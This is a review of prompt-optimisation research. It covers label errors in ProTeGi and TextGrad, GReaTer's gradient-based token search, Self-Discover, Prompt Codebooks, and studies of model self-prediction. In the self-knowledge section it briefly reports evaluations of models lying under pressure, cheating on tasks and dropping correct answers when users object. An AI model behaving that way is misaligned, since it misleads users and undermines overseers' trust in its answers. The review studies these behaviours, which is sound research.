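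One of the best prompts for Web of Lies had eight sections. Melcer and colleagues removed each in turn and found that the third mattered. It told the model never to accept "unknown" too soon, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That claim is false because in some puzzles nobody can determine whether a person is lying.

They traced the instruction to a mistake by a second model, which judged the answers in that run without seeing the labels. The target model had answered "unknown" for three people. The judge concluded that all three were telling the truth, although one person's status could not be determined. The criticism then generalised this mistake into a false rule, which the next prompt included.

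The rule raised accuracy because "unknown" is seldom the right answer. When the optimiser had the correct labels, some of which were "unknown", it wrote gentler advice, such as trying several approaches first. Claude often followed this advice only partway and gave up, so the more truthful prompts scored lower.

### How strong is the evidence?

A result of "no significant difference" means little if the test was unlikely to find one. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. For a large difference, 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs, the comparisons of wrong and correct labels had a power of 0.79 with 30 runs per version, but only 0.12 with five. So if wrong labels did this much harm in the searches with validation, which had five runs per version, each test had an 88% chance of missing it.

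This weakness matters because ProTeGi and TextGrad both test their prompts before keeping them, so the comparisons closest to normal use have the least statistical power. The 30-run tests could also have missed smaller effects. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the same calculation gives a power of only about 0.36.

The low power also limits what can be concluded about validation. In the main experiment, validation produced no significant improvement, whereas Wang and colleagues had found it essential. This may be partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fewer harmful revisions than GPT-4 Turbo, the older model that Wang and colleagues used. In a follow-up on Web of Lies with more runs, Melcer and colleagues found that choosing among five candidates beat accepting every revision, but testing a single candidate before accepting it did not. At least in that setting, validation helped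 by selecting good prompts rather than by blocking bad ones.

These results all come from one model and very short starting prompts, which leave a lot for general advice to improve. A prompt that already covers format and method might gain more from criticism of specific errors.

### Useful methods, misleading name

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a criticism carries information about the error as a gradient does. If it did, changing the labels would change the search's result, and repeated training would fit the labels more closely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had called gradients a metaphor, so their method doesn't depend on that idea. Criticism from the three calls consistently improved on the starting prompt, so someone who only wants a better prompt has no reason to stop using it. The experiment used a single prompt, so it doesn't show whether passing criticism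 back through a chain helps to find the faulty component.

The choice of which answers to criticise still matters. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, started from a prompt with an accuracy of 74.1%. One revision based on a wrong answer raised it to 88.9%, while one based on a right answer lowered it to 38.5%. Feedback from wrong answers also did better on each of three benchmarks. This is compatible with the finding about wrong labels, because a wrong label still gives the optimiser an apparent failure to fix. But after 12 steps of criticising only failures, the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. Their method therefore also tests each revision on questions that the original prompt got right.

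Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, treat prompt optimisation as ordinary trial and error because the analogy between written criticism and gradients fails. Their simplest method gives a model the current prompt and a summary of its errors, samples three varied rewrites, and keeps the best if it beats the current prompt. It averaged 80.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 80.7% for a team of agents that wrote and ran code to diagnose the errors. Both methods used information about errors, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would work without it.

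Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, did remove it. The control is essentially APE, with a new random set of solved examples for each prompt. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, it matched the average accuracy of GEPA, a newer method based on written criticism, using fewer than half as many trials. The control was better at following precise instructions, while GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA's multi-document questions.

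## GReaTer: gradients against self-written prompts on the same models

Unlike ProTeGi and TextGrad, which use gradients only in name, GReaTer uses real ones. It runs on models that can also write their own prompts, so the two approaches can be compared directly. In *GREATER*, Das, Kamoi and colleagues (2025) improved prompts for two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using both GReaTer, which searches for prompts with the model's gradients, and four existing methods in which the same model writes its own prompts.

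Das and colleagues expected gradients to outperform self-written prompts because small models seemed to be poor optimisers, and a gradient can be computed even when a model can't explain its errors in words. They cite Zhang and colleagues, whose OPRO experiments with Llama 2 mostly failed. In a warm-up for those experiments, Llama 2 13B received pairs of numbers with the error each pair produced, and had to suggest a better pair. It replied that it had tried gradient descent, "but it is not working as expected", and asked for help.

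### Replacing one token

GReaTer's starting prompt is "Use proper logical reasoning and think step by step", followed by a sentence asking for "the actual correct answer". The prompt goes between the question and the model's reasoning. Each search step tries to improve one token of the prompt.

1. Take five training questions. For each, list the ten tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, given the question and the part of the prompt before the chosen position. Keep the tokens that appear on all five lists.
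2. Run the model on training questions with the current prompt, and let it write out its reasoning.
3. Add an extraction phrase, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and read off the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient, and use the gradient to rank the tokens from the first step.
5. Try the top three in the prompt and keep the one with the lowest loss.

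The search then moves to the next position, continuing for 105 steps in total. It can also lengthen the prompt by adding positions until the model proposes an end-of-text token.

GReaTer ranks tokens with the same first-order score as AutoPrompt, but it ranks only tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and it measures the loss after the model has generated its reasoning.

### The loss and its fluency term

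The loss has two parts:

$$L=-\log P(y\mid x,p,r,e)+\lambda\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{i=1}^{|p|}\log P(p_i\mid x,p_{<i})\Big)$$

Here x is the question, p the prompt, r the model's reasoning, e the extraction phrase and y the correct answer. The first term is the usual loss on the correct answer. The second is the prompt's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its wording a lower probability. If the model gives every token in the prompt a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. λ, which Das and colleagues set to 0.2, is the weight on this fluency term.

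Taken literally, this formula would give fluency a lot of weight. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 25 would add 1.0 to the loss, while raising the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would subtract only 0.59. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026), which adapts GReaTer, uses the logarithm of the perplexity and describes this as following GReaTer. With the logarithm, the same rise adds only about 0.04. Das and colleagues consider the fluency term less important anyway, since every candidate is already a likely token.

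### Why the gradient has to include the reasoning

AutoPrompt's loss scores the answer a model gives immediately, which suited BERT. Newer models usually reason before answering, and the prompt that produces the best immediate answers may work poorly when the model reasons first.

Suppose a question lists some fruit and some furniture and asks for the number of fruits. The search is choosing between two tokens, with these (invented) probabilities of the correct answer:

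| Token | Answering at once | Answering after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "total" | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "addition" | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A search that scores immediate answers picks "total" over "addition", because "total" has a loss of 1.20 and "addition" has a loss of 1.61. But the model will reason before it answers, and "addition" then has the lower loss, 0.11 against 0.36. The search follows its gradient correctly but picks the worse prompt, because it minimises the loss on immediate answers instead of the loss on answers given after reasoning.

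To test this, Das and colleagues removed the reasoning from the gradient calculation and changed nothing else. They used two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, recommending a film and tracking five objects as people swap them. Accuracy dropped substantially with both models. The older gradient methods, which also ignore reasoning, did badly on the tracking task too. With Llama, AutoPrompt's prompt scored 38% and PEZ's 35%, compared with 70% for GReaTer's. *GREATERPROMPT* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025), which describes a toolkit by members of the same team, reports that the stock phrase "Let's think step by step" scored 49% on this task, higher than both AutoPrompt's and PEZ's prompts.

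GReaTer's gradient captures only part of a token's effect. It is computed with the reasoning held fixed, so it estimates how a change to the prompt would alter the answer that follows, but not whether a new token would make the model solve the problem differently. Testing the top three tokens would reveal this difference if the model wrote new reasoning for each, but the paper describes the test only as a forward pass on the training set.

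### Results on Gemma and Llama

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first row uses the prompt "Let's think step by step", and the next four rows are methods in which the model wrote its own prompts. PE2 is related to ProTeGi but uses a more elaborate meta-prompt. FOLIO is a set of logic problems in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

| Method | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Llama | BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma | BIG-Bench Hard, Llama | FOLIO, Gemma | FOLIO, Llama |
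|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Step by step" | 88.6 | 79.6 | 71.7 | 62.2 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
| APE | 88.6 | 79.9 | 71.7 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 57.6 |
| ProTeGi | 88.6 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 58.6 |
| PE2 | 88.6 | 80.1 | 68.9 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| TextGrad | 87.8 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 58.5 | 67.5 | 56.2 |
| GReaTer | 89.4 | 82.6 | 76.6 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 62.6 |

GReaTer has the highest score in every column, though it ties with PE2 on FOLIO with Llama. Its lead is clear only on BIG-Bench Hard, where it beat the best self-written prompts by 3.7 points on Gemma and 5.6 on Llama. Each BIG-Bench Hard score is an average over 21 tasks with about 100 test questions each, so it has a standard deviation of about one point from the random choice of questions.

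On GSM8K, the leads are 0.8 and 1.5 points, and each score has a standard deviation of about one point. FOLIO has only 203 test questions. GReaTer's lead there on Gemma is about three questions, or two if the score of 68.5% in the paper's appendix is correct.

The self-written prompts were often no better than "Let's think step by step". They scored lower in nine of the 24 combinations of method, model and dataset, and the same in five.

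### What the two kinds of search wrote

Many of the ties occurred because the search returned the stock phrase "Let's think step by step". APE, ProTeGi and PE2 all returned it on GSM8K with Gemma, so GReaTer's lead there is over a phrase that people wrote in 2022. On the 21 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with Gemma, ProTeGi returned it 12 times and an empty prompt twice.

Gemma got its task as optimiser wrong in some of the other prompts. For the film task, PE2's prompt is an instruction to find a film similar to Braveheart, Dances with Wolves, Pulp Fiction and Schindler's List, which come from a single question, even though the prompt is used with every question. For a task about translation errors, ProTeGi's prompt is a list of tips on writing good prompts.

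GReaTer's prompts are easier to follow than AutoPrompt's but still odd. Llama's best prompt for counting objects begins "Use only addition. Add think step by step", and it scored 90%, compared with 67% for the stock phrase. For judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the search produced a prompt asking Llama to imagine being a journalist who had covered ice hockey in Minnesota.

The prompt for tracking objects ends "as given above Alice has got originaly the following as follows". This probably works because the model has to continue from it. The natural way to do so is to list what Alice and the others hold at the start, which is a sensible first step. A person writing an instruction would be more likely to describe that step than to begin it.

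### Against prompts from much larger models

Das and colleagues also compared GReaTer's prompts with prompts that larger models wrote. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and average accuracy over five BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

| Method and optimiser model | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, five tasks | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE, GPT-4 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 89.2 | 67.0 |
| ProTeGi, GPT-4 | 81.1 | 59.8 | 89.3 | 69.8 |
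| PE2, GPT-4 | 81.5 | 60.6 | 89.6 | 66.8 |
| OPRO, PaLM 2-L | 82.3 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 64.6 |
| GReaTer, the target model itself | 82.6 | 71.6 | 89.4 | 75.4 |

GReaTer had a large advantage in this comparison because it chose every token by its effect on the model being tested. The prompts in the first four rows came from earlier papers, and prompts usually lose accuracy when moved to another model. OPRO's, for example, came from searches that scored candidates on Google's models. Neither GPT-4 nor PaLM 2-L was given Llama's or Gemma's results to use in revising the prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradients from an 8-billion-parameter model are better than GPT-4's judgement. An experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, in which GReaTer averaged 53.6% and the best set of GPT-4 prompts averaged 46.0%, has the same problem.

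The five tasks, which Das and colleagues say they chose at random, also happened to suit GReaTer. According to Zheng and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" averages 56.4% on them with Llama, so GReaTer gained 15.2 points, compared with 6.5 over all 21 tasks. If both papers used the same runs, the average gain on the other 16 tasks was just under four points.

Moving every prompt to a new model is a fairer test. The prompts GReaTer found with Llama averaged 76.2% on Gemma, higher than those it found with Gemma itself, while PE2's prompts from Llama averaged 69.6%. In the other direction, GReaTer lost much of its advantage. Its average on Llama fell from 71.6% to 64.6% when the prompts came from Gemma, though this still beat ProTeGi's 59.0%. On Gemma 2 27B, GReaTer's prompts from Llama and ProTeGi's from GPT-4 scored about the same, averaging 75.0% and 74.4%. Neither set was tuned for that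 model.

### Was the comparison fair?

GReaTer and the methods using self-written prompts were compared on the same models and test questions, with the same 50 training and 100 validation questions for each BIG-Bench Hard task. This makes the comparison fairer than most in this field, but several differences still favoured GReaTer.

The starting prompt matters most. ProTeGi and the others probably started from "Let's think step by step", since they returned it so often. GReaTer started from its own longer prompt, and the paper doesn't give that prompt's score without any search. Of GReaTer's 42 prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, 15 still end with "Finally give the actual correct answer", and every one of them still begins with "Use". For one Gemma task, the search returned the starting prompt with only a comma missing. The GSM8K prompt for Llama differs from the starting prompt by only a few words.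 Some of GReaTer's lead may therefore come from its starting prompt, which a person wrote.

Das and colleagues tested whether the starting prompt matters by beginning one search from "Use no thinking just feeling." The final prompt scored 55%, compared with 56% when the search began from the usual prompt. This suggests that GReaTer can recover from a bad starting prompt, but the test covered only one task and doesn't show how good the usual prompt was before the search.

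TextGrad seems to have had the opposite problem. Its prompt for Gemma on picking the more sarcastic of two statements included an instruction to end with "a numerical value", although the correct answer is a letter. That instruction makes sense for counting objects, but the search never removed it. A different starting prompt might have raised TextGrad's scores without any improvement in the method.

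On two 80-gigabyte graphics processors, GReaTer's search took about five hours on the film task and TextGrad's took about 14. Das and colleagues argue that the gap should grow on hard tasks, because methods that use written criticism put all the wrong answers into one long prompt, and the computation needed to process a prompt rises with the square of its length. But ProTeGi gives the optimiser only four errors at a time and TextGrad uses about three questions per step, so their prompts needn't get longer as errors increase.

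Both approaches had the same labels, but GReaTer could extract more information from them because its loss, like APE's log-probability score, carries more detail than right or wrong. Written criticism uses labels loosely, as the experiment with deliberately wrong answers showed for Claude. This difference is a strength of gradients rather than an unfairness in the comparison, and it may explain part of the result.

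### How much credit belongs to the gradient?

In GReaTer, the model proposes the tokens and the gradient only ranks them. Comparing the five lists leaves at most ten candidates, all of which fit the question and the prompt so far. GReaTer then tests three of them directly.

A simple control for the gradient's contribution would be to choose three of the proposed tokens at random, test them, and keep the best. Das and colleagues don't report one. They show that a gradient through the reasoning works better than one that ignores it, but not how much the gradient improves on random choice. Direct testing might account for much of the improvement, especially since a token's rank within a shortlist was a poor predictor of whether it would help in the experiments with ADAPT.

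*PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model rewrite its own prompt and uses the loss to decide what to keep, without computing any gradient. The method hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures the change in loss. If hiding a sentence raises the loss, the sentence was helping. The method then shows the model which parts did harm, along with a question that was hard for it, and the model writes new versions. The method needs the probability the model assigns to a given answer, but not the model's weights.

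With Qwen2.5 14B as both optimiser and target, PMPO averaged 80.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. EvoPrompt, which combines existing prompts as a genetic algorithm does, averaged 78.0%, OPRO 77.0% and the stock phrase 75.2%. On GSM8K, PMPO scored 94.0% and APE 93.9%. PMPO computes the loss on the reference answer without having the model reason first, which hurt performance in GReaTer's ablation. It probably does less harm here, because PMPO only has to choose between complete instructions that a model wrote, and it can also use accuracy for the final choice. PMPO and GReaTer have not been tested on the same model, so we can't tell from their scores which is better.

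### Small models have changed

Gemma 2 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and small models have since become better at writing prompts. In 2025, *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* attributed the failures of small optimisers partly to vague instructions, and found that these models could write effective prompts when given detailed patterns to follow. Qwen3.5-9B, about the size of Gemma 2 9B, has since improved its own prompts as an agent.

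Larger models may have less to gain from either approach. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* (2025) found that the benefit of methods that use only a model's outputs shrank steadily with size, in tests on models up to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Das and colleagues saw a hint of the same pattern with gradients, as Gemma, the stronger model, gained less than Llama. Zheng and colleagues recommend gradients for small models and written feedback for large ones. Their experiments don't test this advice, because they ran the gradient method on Llama 3 8B and most of the written-feedback methods on GPT-3.5.

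### A newer comparison, on relation extraction

Chakma and colleagues compared the approaches in 2026 on two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. The task is relation extraction, which means identifying how two things named in a sentence are connected. For each of five relations, the model gets the relation's name (such as "founded by"), a description, one example sentence and a new sentence, and answers yes or no. In at least 95% of cases, none of the five is correct, so false alarms are a constant risk.

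The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on two datasets, measured after ten rounds for most methods. RPO is a method in the style of ProTeGi, in which a model explains successes and failures and rewrites the prompt. ETGPO first sorts the failures into categories, then revises the prompt once. GradPO is a new gradient method.

| Method | Qwen3, TACRED | Qwen3, FewRel | Gemma 3, TACRED | Gemma 3, FewRel |
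|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 24.0 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 25.3 |
| RPO | 28.3 | 36.3 | 11.7 | 32.2 |
| EvoPrompt | 24.5 | 35.9 | 10.1 | 35.2 |
| ETGPO | 28.3 | 35.0 | 13.1 | 35.2 |
| GReaTer | 24.0 | 36.2 | 9.9 | 32.0 |
| GradPO | 24.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 32.7 |

The gradient methods have no general advantage here. A model-written prompt did best in three columns and GradPO in one. Most of the written prompts came from larger models, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, but RPO used Qwen3 4B for its Qwen results because that model's prompts did better in validation than the 14B model's. On TACRED, the prompt Qwen3 4B wrote for itself scored about four points higher than prompts found using its gradients.

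This doesn't overturn GReaTer's result on BIG-Bench Hard. The model answers yes or no without reasoning first, so GReaTer's main idea doesn't apply. The starting prompt also explains the task properly, which may favour methods that can rewrite whole sentences over one that changes a single token at a time.

### Letting the model write and the gradient point

Chakma and colleagues developed GradPO mainly as a second stage. A model first finds a good prompt by reasoning about errors, and GradPO then looks for spans (short stretches of wording) worth changing.

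GradPO computes the gradient of the loss at every token in the prompt. A large gradient means the loss is sensitive to that token, so the method starts a span at each of the largest gradients and extends it to neighbouring tokens whose gradients pass a threshold. If four adjacent tokens have gradients of size 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.3, and the threshold is 60% of the peak, the span is the middle two. The target model generates five replacements for each span. The program tries these one span at a time, keeping the best five prompts at each step, then selects the final prompt using validation questions. GradPO uses the gradient only to find where to edit, while GReaTer uses it to choose between tokens.

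A model can also choose which parts of the prompt to edit. In LPO, a model reads some errors, marks a few short spans in the prompt and rewrites them. The table compares one round of each refiner, using Qwen3 4B on TACRED and starting from RPO's prompts.

| Second stage | After 5 rounds of RPO | After 10 rounds of RPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| GReaTer | 25.9 | 28.8 |
| GradPO | 29.0 | 28.9 |
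| LPO | 24.8 | 31.9 |

LPO uses no gradients and scores 31.9 on the dataset, higher than GradPO's 29.0. Chakma and colleagues present the 29.0 as a new best result, ahead of an earlier 27.6.

GradPO was more dependable than LPO. Across 19 combinations of model, dataset and first-stage prompt, GradPO raised the test score in 14, while LPO and GReaTer each raised it in eight. If refinements that failed validation count as no change, the average gain over the 19 was about 0.9 points for GradPO, 0.4 for LPO and 0.2 for GReaTer. LPO's results ranged from a gain of 7.2 points to a loss of 7.4, so anyone with the resources to run both GradPO and LPO and validate the results carefully has good reason to do so.

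GradPO's edits seem to suit mainly the model they were made for. When Chakma and colleagues moved the refined prompts between Qwen and Gemma, the edits helped in only three of eight cases. The search also needs a lot of labelled data for a task described as "few-shot". It drew 20,000 to 30,000 training pairs before balancing them, and each round of validation required 225,000 yes-or-no answers.

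## Self-Discover and tests of self-knowledge: can a model choose its own prompt?

APE, OPRO and GReaTer test candidate prompts or tokens on labelled questions and keep those with the best results. If a model could tell in advance which prompt would work on it, most of that testing would be unnecessary. Several methods let a model choose its own guidance. Some give it only sample questions, while others add a record of past successes or the outputs that each prompt produced. Separate studies have tested whether models can predict their own behaviour.

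### Self-Discover: picking strategies from a list

*Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) gave a model a list of about 40 general problem-solving strategies, such as "Use critical thinking", and had it use three steps to build a plan for each task.

1. **Select.** The model receives the list and a few questions from the task, without their answers, and picks the strategies that seem useful.
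2. **Adapt.** It rewords those strategies to fit the task. For arithmetic, "break the problem into sub-problems" might become "calculate each arithmetic operation in order".
3. **Implement.** It turns the reworded strategies into a plan in JSON, a format made of labelled fields. A human-written plan for some other task shows it what a plan should look like.

The model then answers each question by filling in the plan's fields. Building the plan takes only three calls to the model, and the method doesn't test the plan on labelled questions before using it.

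The table gives accuracy in per cent. T4D (Thinking for Doing) tests whether a model can work out what people in a story believe and choose the right action. MATH is a set of hard mathematics problems, of which Zhou and colleagues used 200. In plan-and-solve, the model writes a plan without being given a list of strategies.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 2-L | T4D, PaLM 2-L | MATH, PaLM 2-L | BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4 | T4D, GPT-4 | MATH, GPT-4 |
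|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56 | 30 | 45 | 58 | 51 | 70.5 |
| Step by step | 60 | 40 | 42 | 75 | 52 | 71 |
| Plan-and-solve | 61 | 42 | 49 | 73 | 53 | 70 |
| Self-Discover | 67 | 69 | 50.5 | 81 | 85 | 73 |

The gains on T4D are very large. On MATH, GPT-4 gained two points over step-by-step reasoning, which is less than the standard error of about three points for 200 questions. There was also little room for better plans to help on MATH, since Zhou and colleagues judged 87.5% of PaLM 2-L's plans correct, meaning that an expert who followed them would reach the answer. About three-quarters of the failures came from calculation mistakes.

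These results don't isolate the effect of choosing strategies, because Self-Discover also rewords them and combines them into a plan. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question 40 times, once with each strategy, and took a majority vote. Self-Discover did better with one answer per question. But the majority vote is a weak baseline because it counts bad strategies as much as good ones, while Self-Discover can leave the bad ones out. A better test of the choice would replace the model's selection with random strategies and keep the other steps.

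Plans from PaLM 2-L also helped GPT-4, and plans from GPT-4 helped Llama 2 70B. This suggests that a plan mostly contains knowledge about the task, so a model can choose a good plan without knowing anything about itself.

### The plan's format and the number of examples

Zhou and colleagues chose JSON partly because earlier work had suggested that it improved reasoning. In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) compared JSON plans with plans in ordinary language, using two newer models that wrote a separate plan for each question. On 200 MATH problems, switching from JSON to ordinary language raised accuracy from 63.5% to 75.5% with Llama 3.1 405B and from 67.5% to 76.5% with Mistral Large. These gains came from changing a format that a person had fixed in advance, and they were larger than the gain GPT-4 had made on MATH by using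 Self-Discover.

They also varied how much of the task the model saw before it planned. On T4D, Llama scored 100% with a single JSON plan for the whole task, based on ten questions without answers. When it wrote a new JSON plan for each question and saw only that question, accuracy fell to 73%. Separate plans written in ordinary language scored 79%, or 86% if the model also saw five other questions. T4D questions closely resemble one another, so the extra ones probably helped the model see what the task required. On the more varied BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Llama's accuracy differed by at most about two points between one plan per task and one per question.

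### Prompt Codebooks: choosing with a track record

Self-Discover gives the model no feedback on whether its strategies worked. *Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) added that feedback. Its method, Prompt Codebook Optimization (PCO), maintains a list of 16 short instructions. For each question, an 8-billion-parameter model picks four of them in one call, combines them into a prompt in a second, and answers the question in a third.

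During training, a critic explains what went wrong and the model rewrites the instructions, much as in TextGrad. PCO also keeps a success rate for each instruction, which the model sees when it chooses. After each training question, the rate r of every instruction used changes to

$$r\leftarrow 0.7\,r+0.3\,o$$

where o is 1 if the answer was fully correct and 0 otherwise. An instruction with a rate of 0.50 rises to 0.65 after a success, then falls to 0.455 after a failure.

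These rates are a rough guide, because all four instructions in a prompt get the same credit even if only one mattered. Every rate also starts at 0, so an untried instruction has the same rate as one that has always failed. If the model just followed the rates, it would keep returning to whatever had succeeded early. PCO therefore draws instructions at random, favouring those with higher rates, for some training questions. It does this for every question at first and for 15% by the end.

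Without these random draws, the model's choices varied much less on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions such as including exactly two numbers. The entropy of its choices, a measure of variety, fell from 3.76 bits to 2.17, roughly equivalent to going from an even choice among 14 instructions to an even choice among four or five.

Across six benchmarks, PCO raised the average score from 45.2 to 58.7 on Qwen3-8B and from 35.5 to 49.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. GEPA, the strongest alternative, reached 54.8 and 44.5. The next table shows the percentage of constraints that Llama satisfied on IFBench when Nath and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

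| Version | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Full method | 34.6% |
| Without the trained chooser | 31.5% |
| Without rewriting from criticism | 29.5% |
| Starting from random instructions | 29.3% |
| Without random draws in training | 28.3% |
| No optimisation at all | 31.0% |

Training the model to choose prompts improved results by about three points. The starting list mattered more, since PCO did worse than no optimisation unless it began with instructions modelled on strategies that people had designed. The model had learned from labelled questions to choose well from a good list.

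Among the six instructions that Nath and colleagues list for IFBench, the lower an instruction's success rate, the more often the trained model used it. The model used the instruction about word counts most, 222 times, although it had the lowest success rate, 18%. An instruction to verify the answer in several steps had the highest success rate, 81%, but the model used it least, 82 times.

This may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than poor judgement by the model. A model would naturally pick the word-count instruction for questions with a word limit, and these may be hard with any prompt. Nath and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between general-purpose and specialised instructions. Testing whether the model chose well would require answering the same questions with different instructions and comparing the scores.

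### Comparing answers, or training a separate judge

In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a model compares the outputs of two prompts without access to the correct answers. If one banking prompt produces a single label and the other produces a paragraph of explanation, the model can identify which output follows the task. It can also detect a skipped step or a contradiction.

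The comparison is less reliable when both outputs look reasonable. Suppose a customer has found a lost card and asks whether it still works. One prompt produces the label "card lost" and the other produces "link to existing card". If the model misunderstands the labels, the misunderstanding that would lead it to give the wrong answer may also lead it to prefer that answer. A question with a known correct label would expose this error.

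*Automatic Prompt Selection* (2024) uses a separately trained scorer, rather than the target model, to choose the prompt. The scorer can learn from results which prompts suit which questions. Its success would show that prompt quality is predictable, but not that the target model could predict it.

### Does a model know how it will behave?

A model has to predict its own behaviour to choose a prompt for itself without trying it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this ability in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of accuracy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, each run with and without extended reasoning.

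One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each subject of a multiple-choice exam, such as law or chemistry. The researchers then asked the model to predict these rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 when predicted and measured rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

A positive correlation isn't enough to show self-knowledge. If most models give in more easily on law than on chemistry, any model that has learned this pattern will predict its own behaviour fairly well. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well a model's behaviour could be predicted from other models alone.

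| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
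| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. A model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). When the researchers gave a model its own measured results on other parts of an evaluation, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst with the same results, reached 0.28.

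The last column is the closest to choosing a prompt, since it concerns how often a model answers correctly. Self-knowledge can add the least there, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in that column is specific to the individual model, so a model could predict its accuracy quite well from general knowledge.

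Across all nine evaluations, the predictions contained a little information about the individual model. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour. Part of that correlation may come from reading the questions carefully, which an outsider could also do. The frontier models were not measurably better than the smaller ones at predicting themselves.

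When models predicted harmful behaviours from a description, their predictions were also 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A bias like this needn't affect the choice between two prompts, because adding the same amount to both predictions leaves their order unchanged. But sometimes a model predicted that it would never misbehave in any situation, so its predictions were all the same and couldn't be used to rank the prompts.

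### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes tasks that are closer to prompt choice. In one, a model sees a prompt before and after an edit and predicts whether its answer will change. In another, it sees three edits and picks the one most likely to change its answer. The researchers then run the model several times on each prompt to check whether it was right.

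Even strong models can mispredict their own behaviour on simple problems. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a grade-school maths problem, and both answered no when asked whether adding a short misleading statement to the prompt would change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

A coding example shows how a sensible prediction can be wrong. The original prompt asked for a function that returns the largest element of a list, and Claude Opus 4.7 used a loop in two of five attempts. The edited prompt also told it to introduce variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_". Opus predicted that it would still call Python's built-in `max` function and give the new variables dummy values, but it wrote a loop all five times. The prediction matched what a competent programmer might do, but the variable names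 had made Opus more likely to write a loop.

Scoring has to account for easy guesses. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time without using any information about the edit. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline that uses only how often each outcome occurs. Across 18 models, they found limited skill beyond this baseline. Some smaller models showed more skill than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

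Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions improved overall skill in three families of open models, with some transfer to tasks outside the training. Tests across different models suggest that much of the improvement could come from learning how models behave, and the researchers do not interpret it as a model learning to observe its own decision process.

### A more favourable result

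Binder, Chua and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses, and compared each one with another model trained to imitate it from a limited record of its behaviour. They took the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to facts about itself.

Blandfort and Pawar argue that this outsider was too weak a comparison, since it could lose just because the record was short. They consider the measured behaviour of many other models a stronger one. They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the models could learn narrow predictions. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the training.

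The two studies may also have measured different abilities. *Looking Inward* concerned single responses, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* mostly concerned rates over many questions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to report a property of the response it is about to give, because the computation that produces the response also represents that property. No single computation represents how often the model will do something across hundreds of questions. If this explanation is right, a model would have more difficulty choosing its own prompt, because a prompt's accuracy is also a rate over many questions.

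### Why ranking prompts is a different task

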